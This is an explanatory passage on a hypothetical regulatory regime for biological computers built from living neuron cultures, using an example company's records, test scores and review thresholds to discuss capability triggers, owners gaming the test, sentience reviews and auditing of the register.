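The entries are more useful together. Neither the number of units nor the owner's name would reveal that one customer rents three-quarters of the units for undisclosed work. That would be worth asking about even if every machine performed badly.

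Purchase records for cells can help an inspector check the number of units. If cultures live for up to six months, 400 units need at least 800 new cultures a year. If Harbour bought 2,000, the inspector would need to find out whether its cells were dying early or it had more units, possibly as many as 1,000. This check would fail if the company grew its own cells, unless the inspector could also see its laboratory records.

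For the standard test, both the living cultures and a conventional program would learn the same unfamiliar control task. Chips without cells would show how much of the score came from the surrounding software. Harbour's results are:

| System | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 20 units with empty chips | 33 |
| 20 units with living cells | 41 |
| 40 connected units with living cells | 42 |
| Small conventional program, same number of attempts | 38 |
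| Small conventional program, same time and energy | 96 |

The living cells beat the program when both get the same number of attempts, but lose badly when both get the same time and energy. Their own contribution is the difference between their score and that of the empty chips:

- 20 units: 41 − 33 = 8 points
- 40 units: 42 − 33 = 9 points, if 40 empty chips also score 33

Doubling the number of units therefore raises the cells' contribution by only an eighth.

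In this example, a review is required if the living cells at least match the conventional program for the same time and energy, and doubling the number of units also raises the cells' contribution by at least a quarter. Harbour meets neither condition. Either result alone could be harmless, since a culture might beat a cheap computer at one narrow task without improving at a larger scale, or improve steadily from a level too low to be useful.

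The figure of a quarter is as arbitrary as 34 qubits, because nobody has tested enough connected units to know how large an improvement would be worrying. A regulator should publish its reasons for choosing a number and set a date for reconsidering it. The test would also need to be repeated, since a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The test would use little machine time. If each unit is tested five times, for half an hour each time, the two groups of 20 and the group of 40 would need 200 unit-hours, about 2% of what 400 units can provide in a day. Paying people to design a fair test and run it independently would cost much more, but many sites could share the design cost.

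An owner who wanted to avoid a review could easily get a low score, because few settings consistently produce learning. The tester should therefore use both the best published settings and the ones customers use. Even then, the company might have found better settings and kept them secret.

People worried about sentience would need a separate trigger. If Harbour replaced its flat cultures with organoids of 2 million neurons, its test score might stay the same and so not reach the trigger for concentrated power. The change in size and structure could still justify an ethical review. The same record could include both triggers, but different experts should examine the results.

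The register would be short at first, since few customers own or rent these machines yet. A regulator could exempt sites with only a few units, as long as owners could not avoid the duty by splitting a large site into small ones. The regulator would need legal power to demand the records and enter the building, which the organoid proposal does not provide.

Officials could use a customer list, like a register of chips, to harass a critic, so an outside auditor should check who has looked at the list and why. For facilities that the government runs itself, the record should also go to an audit office that answers to the legislature, because an agency that answers to the president might overlook the president's own living-neuron site.
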